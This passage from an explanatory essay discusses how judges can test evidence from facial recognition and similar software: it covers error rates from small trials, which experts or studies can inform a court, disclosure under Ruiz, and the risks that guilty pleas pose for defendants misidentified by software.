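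A perfect score on a small test can also mislead a judge. If a tool's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. So a company that reports 100 trials without an error has not ruled out an error rate of about 3%. To show with 95% confidence that a live camera wrongly flags fewer than one stranger in 6,000, a tester would need to scan about 18,000 strangers without a false alert. A judge should therefore ask how many trials there were.

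Whether police used the tool properly is usually the easiest question for a judge, because the answer depends on ordinary facts: which picture police searched, whether anyone edited it, who chose the candidate, and what police did to check. The wrongful arrests suggest that it is also the most neglected question.

### Who can tell them

The table compares the main ways of getting this information to a judge.

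| Source | How the tool works | How often it errs in such cases | Whether police used it properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent validation study | No | Yes, if the conditions were similar | No |
| Defence expert with access | Yes for written rules, partly for neural networks | Can check the vendor's tests or run new ones | Yes, if police kept the records |
| Adviser whom the court appoints | Can explain the general method | Can interpret existing tests | Only if somebody supplies the records |
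| Officer's answers on a warrant form | No | Only if someone has tested the tool | Yes, if the answers are honest |

Of these, a validation study takes the fewest resources per case, because one good study can serve every judge who later deals with the same version of the tool. It goes out of date when the vendor updates the software. It is also useful only if the reader can tell a good study from a bad one, and Kovera and McAuliff's results suggest that many judges cannot do so unaided. Judges can reasonably rely on an independent laboratory's name on the study instead of reading it closely, provided the laboratory chose the test cases.

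A defence expert can cover all three questions and has a strong incentive to look for mistakes, but experts are expensive. Critics of Rule 707 worried about costs for poorly funded litigants, and most criminal defendants in America cannot pay for their own lawyer, let alone an expert to read 170,000 lines of code. Courts can pay for experts, but a defence lawyer must first persuade a judge that an expert is necessary, which is hard to do without knowing what the expert would find.

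Federal judges can also appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706, but they rarely do. In a Federal Judicial Center survey published in 1993, only about a fifth of the judges who responded had ever appointed one, though most thought it could help. A neutral adviser would have been useful in *Loomis*, where the justices wanted an explanation and neither side could give one. However, an adviser has less incentive than the defence to search for an embarrassing error log. An adviser can also falsely reassure the judge by explaining how a program is supposed to work, when the case may depend on how it actually worked, as the Horizon cases did.

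None of these people is normally present when a judge reads a warrant application at night. The judge may have only the officer's answers and a sentence or two summarising any validation study. Expert help with warrants therefore has to come in advance. A court system could keep a public file on each tool that local police use, short enough for a judge to read in three minutes. The file would give the tool's test results in plain counts and list its known weaknesses, and an adviser would update it when the software changes.

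### When the defendant pleads guilty

Defence experts and disclosure orders mainly help defendants who fight their cases, and most defendants do not. Jo Hamilton, a well-known Horizon defendant, pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office dropped a charge of theft. She had done nothing dishonest with the money, but could not show that the computer was wrong. Arteaga won his appeal over the facial recognition search. He then reportedly took a plea deal, after nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, so no jury considered the information that the court had ordered prosecutors to disclose.

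In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require prosecutors to disclose, before a defendant pleads guilty, material that would merely undermine their witnesses. A prosecutor could argue that a program's error rate is such material. Some states require broader disclosure. Washington State requires police to disclose their use of facial recognition to defendants before trial, but this can still be after a guilty plea.

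So when prosecutors disclose evidence matters as much as what they disclose. If they had to hand over the candidate list, the pictures and the tool's test results with any plea offer, a defence lawyer could at least notice if the software had searched the wrong photograph. Before accepting a guilty plea, a federal judge must also find that it has a factual basis. The judge could use that hearing to ask whether software first identified the defendant and what other evidence there is. Asking would take a few seconds, but a defendant who wants to go home that day has little reason to welcome the question.
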